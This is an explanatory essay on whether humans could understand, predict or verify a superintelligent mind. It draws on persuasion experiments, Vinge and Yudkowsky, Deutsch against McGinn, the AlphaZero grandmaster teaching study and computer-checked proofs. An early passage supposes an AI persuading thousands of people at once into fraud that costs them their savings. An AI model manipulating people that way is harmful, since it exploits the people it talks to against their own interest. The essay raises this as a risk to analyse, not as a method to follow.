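Hackenburg's results contradict the broader claim that human persuasion is close to the best possible. In this setting, the AI changed opinions about one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested as worded, because it covered only acts against a person's own interest. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an act, and it is not obviously a loss. Donating does cost money, but they had already discounted donations in an earlier test, where people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Giving away part of £1 is even weaker evidence.

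A direct test would have to let an AI talk people into something that harms them, which is hard to do ethically. Human fraudsters do persuade victims to hand over their savings, often after weeks of messages. An AI could keep up such messages with thousands of people at once, and so find more of those who would give in. That could make it a far more successful fraudster than a skilled human, even if it were no better at persuading any one person.

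## Whether humans could understand a much more capable mind

In the persuasion experiments, people could follow everything the AI wrote. A much more capable mind might use ideas that nobody could follow, even with explanation. Some philosophers think there must be ideas that evolved brains can't grasp, while the physicist David Deutsch defends universality, the claim that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Even without following a mind's thoughts, we can predict some things about it.

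### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vinge tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that our predictions fail once such minds exist. Yudkowsky, who quotes this account in *Vingean uncertainty*, thinks this conclusion is only half true and uses a chess game to explain why.

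Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted. So the programmers of a superhuman chess machine cannot predict its exact moves unaided, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out. But they can be more confident that it will win than that it will make any particular move.

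Suppose a grandmaster writes down, before each of Deep Blue's moves, the probability she gives each legal move. Yudkowsky imagines a second machine, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. She is equally unsure what either machine will play next, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If the moves she considers blunders have a total probability of 10 per cent on each turn, RandomBlue has a 1.5 per cent chance of getting through 40 moves without making one. When Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should suspect that she has missed a reason for playing it.

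Her confidence depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. Yudkowsky thinks we could recognise good design even without that knowledge. If people found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

Confidence also depends on the setting. People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence would not surprise them there. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. A mind acting in the wider world has far more options, and people may not know what they all are.

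### Describing a mind from outside

Vinge compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, replies that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they already have sciences of mind, from computer science to the study of animal behaviour. Hanson therefore expects us to understand a good deal about many possible minds, including some much more capable than ours.

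The technology writer Ramez Naam, also quoted by Vinding, considers an extreme case, the "Matrioshka Brain", a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. Physics limits how much such a computer could calculate over the star's lifetime, and the speed of light sets a minimum delay for messages between two of them. Because even their resources would be finite, Naam expects programs inside them to compete, and he thinks game theory and evolutionary theory describe some of that competition. Humans can therefore describe such computers in a way that no chimpanzee could describe a human city.

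This answers the comparison with goldfish well, but it concerns only the general features of a mind. An accountant at a physics institute may know its electricity bill and its rivals for funding without understanding any of its physics. The economic part of the description is also less certain than the physical part, because economists developed their theories by studying people, who cannot copy themselves or merge their memories.

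Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the comparison by email, with Vinge taking part. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that even insects predict people to some extent. Butterflies fly away from large animals, which saves them from some people with nets, and cockroaches thrive in human kitchens, though both understand hardly anything about people. Similarly, people might make correct and useful predictions about a superintelligence while missing nearly everything that mattered to it.

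Vinge's position in that debate was milder than the goldfish comparison. He said superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson could accept that, but complained that it left little definite to argue about.

### Deutsch's argument for universality

Deutsch makes his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

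1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like. A superintelligence would be a physical object, so a universal computer could carry out all of its thinking.
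3. A person with pencil and paper can follow the instructions of any program, so people are universal too.
4. People therefore differ from any other mind only in speed and memory as far as computing goes, and technology can add both.
5. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it. People can create explanations of things far outside their experience, such as the interior of stars, and no higher kind of understanding exists.
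6. People can therefore understand anything that can be understood.

Most computer scientists would accept the first four steps, which concern computing. The move from computing to understanding in step 5 is doubtful.

Following a program by hand is possible only in principle. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person who did one operation a second without ever resting would need

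$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 32\ \text{million years}$$

to work through a single second of such a mind's thinking.

Someone with enough time to work through a more capable mind's calculations by hand would not necessarily understand them. A clerk could multiply and add the numbers in AlphaZero's network and arrive at a superhuman chess move without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with chess. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a similar point about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but does not know the language.

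Even a very simple procedure can have this kind of computing power. Rule 110 starts with a row of black and white cells and adds new rows beneath it. The colour of each new cell depends on the three cells above it, which can form only eight patterns. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this procedure can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row and unlimited space. A patient trainer could probably teach a chimpanzee the eight patterns. With enough paper, the chimpanzee would then be a universal computer, but it still would not understand quantum theory.

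Deutsch thinks people are universal as creators of explanations, a further claim than that they can run any program, and he does not equate running a program with understanding it. He tentatively assumes that this ability arrived in a single jump, along with other features of human thought. He argues against Rees that if our difficulty is not just a lack of speed or memory, then Rees is making "just another claim that the world is not explicable", which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. But Rees could reply that a phenomenon has a good explanation that requires concepts people cannot form. To rule this out, Deutsch has to assume that whatever is explicable is explicable to us, which is what he set out to prove.

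### Whether an enlarged mind is still ours

Deutsch argues that technology can remove the limits of memory and speed. However, some technology leaves the thinker's own mind unchanged. A scientist with a computer can calculate far more than her great-grandmother could, but she still has to take in the results through the same small working memory.

Other technology would change the thinker herself. Suppose an implant lets a woman relate a thousand ideas at once instead of about four, and she then understands a theory she could never follow before. She may be unable to explain it to anyone without the implant, including her former self, just as an adult who understands algebra could not explain it to herself at age five.

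Universality is easy to accept if it means that people could turn themselves into beings that understand more. This is close to Bostrom's view that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. The claim that people with brains like ours could understand everything, given enough time, paper and teaching, is much stronger. The stronger claim is the one that matters for whether a superintelligence could explain itself to us, and the possibility of adding speed and memory to the brain does not support it.

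### The case for blind spots

The opposite view is that human minds have cognitive closure, meaning they are built in a way that prevents them from grasping certain truths. The philosopher Colin McGinn set out the idea in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*. He defines a type of mind as closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never extend to understanding that theory. Monkeys can understand some things that rats cannot, but he presumes that they cannot understand electrons. He sees no reason why human minds should be free of such limits.

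McGinn describes an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could watch water freeze and boil, and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom. The physical world would always seem mysterious to it, although nothing about the world itself would be mysterious. The example shows that a mind could recognise a problem without being able to solve it.

He thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but people can't find that property through introspection, which doesn't show how experience depends on the brain, or by examining the brain, which reveals only cells and signals. He adds that a complete theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. Understanding that theory would seem to require knowing what the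 experience is like, which people cannot know. He concedes that centuries of failure to explain consciousness suggest this limit but don't prove it.

Before McGinn, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He considers it a truism that some limits exist, because the mind is a product of biology like any other organ. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". If Fodor is right, a superintelligence would also be unable to think some thoughts, though they might not be the same ones that we cannot think.

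A finite brain almost certainly has some limits, but we can't infer from its finiteness where they are. Fodor infers fixed limits from a fixed structure, but that inference needs more support, because a laptop also has a fixed structure and can run any program given enough memory. The range of concepts humans can form may or may not be similarly open-ended. To decide between Deutsch and Fodor, we would need a theory of how minds form new concepts, and nobody has a good enough one.

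### Tools and colleagues

McGinn and Chomsky write mainly about what a single human mind can do. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply that limits on an unaided brain need not apply to people with tools and colleagues. Instruments let scientists detect ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, and computers let them model the climate, which nobody can do in their head. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space or quantum physics because they had evolved among slow objects of moderate size. The report would have been wrong, although human brains have changed little since then.

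They also accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of failure. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) had already made this criticism of him. People may be unable to form a correct theory of something, or they may have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, is an example of the second kind, because hardly anyone can picture it but anyone can follow a calculation of how many edges it has. It has 2⁴ = 16 corners, and four edges meet at each one. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

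Quantum mechanics is the most important case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understood it. Boudry and colleagues note that physicists still acquire intuitions about it by comparing quantum states with waves and other familiar things. After years of practice, an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before doing the calculation. Boudry and colleagues expect that if we ever reach the limits of understanding, each advance will take more effort than the last, but no particular advance will be impossible.

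They think McGinn should have to show that no possible combination of tools and colleagues could ever solve the problem of consciousness. That is a fair reply to someone who says it can never be solved. But past success is not a strong argument for the opposite view, because the history of science mostly records problems that people solved. If some truths require concepts we cannot form, we may never have noticed they were missing.

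Collaboration also changes what counts as understanding. Boudry and colleagues write that probably no single scientist understands everything involved in detecting the Higgs boson, though the scientific community does. Each part is clear to at least one scientist. The claim that the community understands the whole would be much weaker if one member were a superintelligence and it alone understood the crucial part.

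### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

There is one direct test of whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman mind. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not know and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

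They first looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker ones it had considered. They kept a pattern as a concept only if it passed two tests. Another AI that lacked the concept had to be able to learn it from examples, and the pattern had to resemble those that occur in AlphaZero's games more closely than those in human games. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

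Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They first chose a move in every position, then studied AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations for the same positions. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

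| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One concept involved improving the pieces on both sides of the board while restricting the opponent, sometimes by exposing one's own king or giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four moves before being taught it and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero never learned and so can ignore.

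Teaching did not always work. One player found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but afterwards missed its move in a new position involving the same concept. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

The results are encouraging but weak. If all the positions were independent trials, a difference this large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. But there were only four players, and positions on the same concept are not independent. Schut and colleagues also describe no control group, so the improvement may have come from easier final positions or from players simply getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. A comparison group that studied positions from human games would have helped rule out these explanations.

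Even if the whole gain came from learning, the study shows only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. The selection favoured teachable concepts, and the students, who were perhaps the people best prepared to learn them, still missed more than half of the moves. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that people can't understand anything a superhuman system has learned, but it doesn't show how much is beyond them. Professional Go after AlphaGo supports the same conclusion, since players improved by learning from the machines but didn't catch up with them.

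### Proofs that people can check but not follow

People can rely on a mathematical result that nobody understands if a computer has checked the proof, whereas a chess player can use only the moves she finds herself.

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, a computer helped prove a theorem without helping mathematicians understand why it was true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. Mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

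A more extreme example concerns whole numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Suppose we want to colour every number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once we include 7,825. Their computer proof was 200 terabytes long. It leaves no reasonable doubt about the answer, but it gives no insight into why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

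The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is shorter than that, but reading its 17 million lines of code at ten seconds a line would still take 24 working years. People can be confident of the result without understanding the proof, because they understand the statement and how the checking programs work.

Someone can even verify a fact they cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend tells him they are different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If she could see no difference, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So if she gets all 20 right, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he has learned nothing about what red and green look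 like.

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir showed that a modest computer can check the answers of a far more powerful machine it does not trust by asking that machine random questions. This works for a huge range of problems that the modest computer almost certainly couldn't solve itself, but only when someone can state the problem precisely. Nobody can state "this policy will make the country better off" precisely enough for a computer to check it this way. If a superintelligence recommended such a policy, people would have to understand its reasons, rely on its record or try the policy and see what happened.

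### Three possible outcomes

When a more capable mind finds something new, people might understand it immediately, understand it only after being taught, or verify it without understanding it.

| Outcome | What people can do with the discovery | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understood at once | Follow the reasoning without special study | Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome |
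| Understood after teaching | Apply the idea to new cases once they have studied it | Some of AlphaZero's chess concepts |
| Only verified | Rely on the result without knowing why it holds | The 200-terabyte colouring proof |

A good test of whether someone understands an idea is whether they can use it when the problem changes. A student who understands why the square root of 2 is not a fraction can adapt the argument to the square root of 3, while someone who knows only that a computer accepted the proof would need the computer again. By this test, the grandmasters at least partly understood some of AlphaZero's concepts, because they found its moves in positions they had not seen.

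Discoveries can move from one row to another. A shorter proof or a better way of teaching may turn a result that people have only verified into one they understand, as often happens when mathematicians rework a difficult proof. Deutsch's view implies that this could eventually happen to everything that has an explanation, while McGinn's implies that people would never understand some explanations. Failure to understand something so far can't show which view is right, because someone may still find a way to explain it. AI systems might also be much better at explaining their ideas than AlphaZero, which could only show its moves and calculations.

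Some truths may also have no short explanation. The colouring might fail at 7,825 only because of an enormous number of separate coincidences. A more capable mind could consider more of them at once, but there might be no deeper reason for it to find.

Even if people could understand any single discovery, they might not have time to understand most of them. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took a month to study, one specialist would need about 60 years to study them all. The world's mathematicians could divide that work among themselves, but they could not keep up with a machine that produced 722 manuscripts every day. Most of its discoveries would go unread, including many that a good student could have understood.
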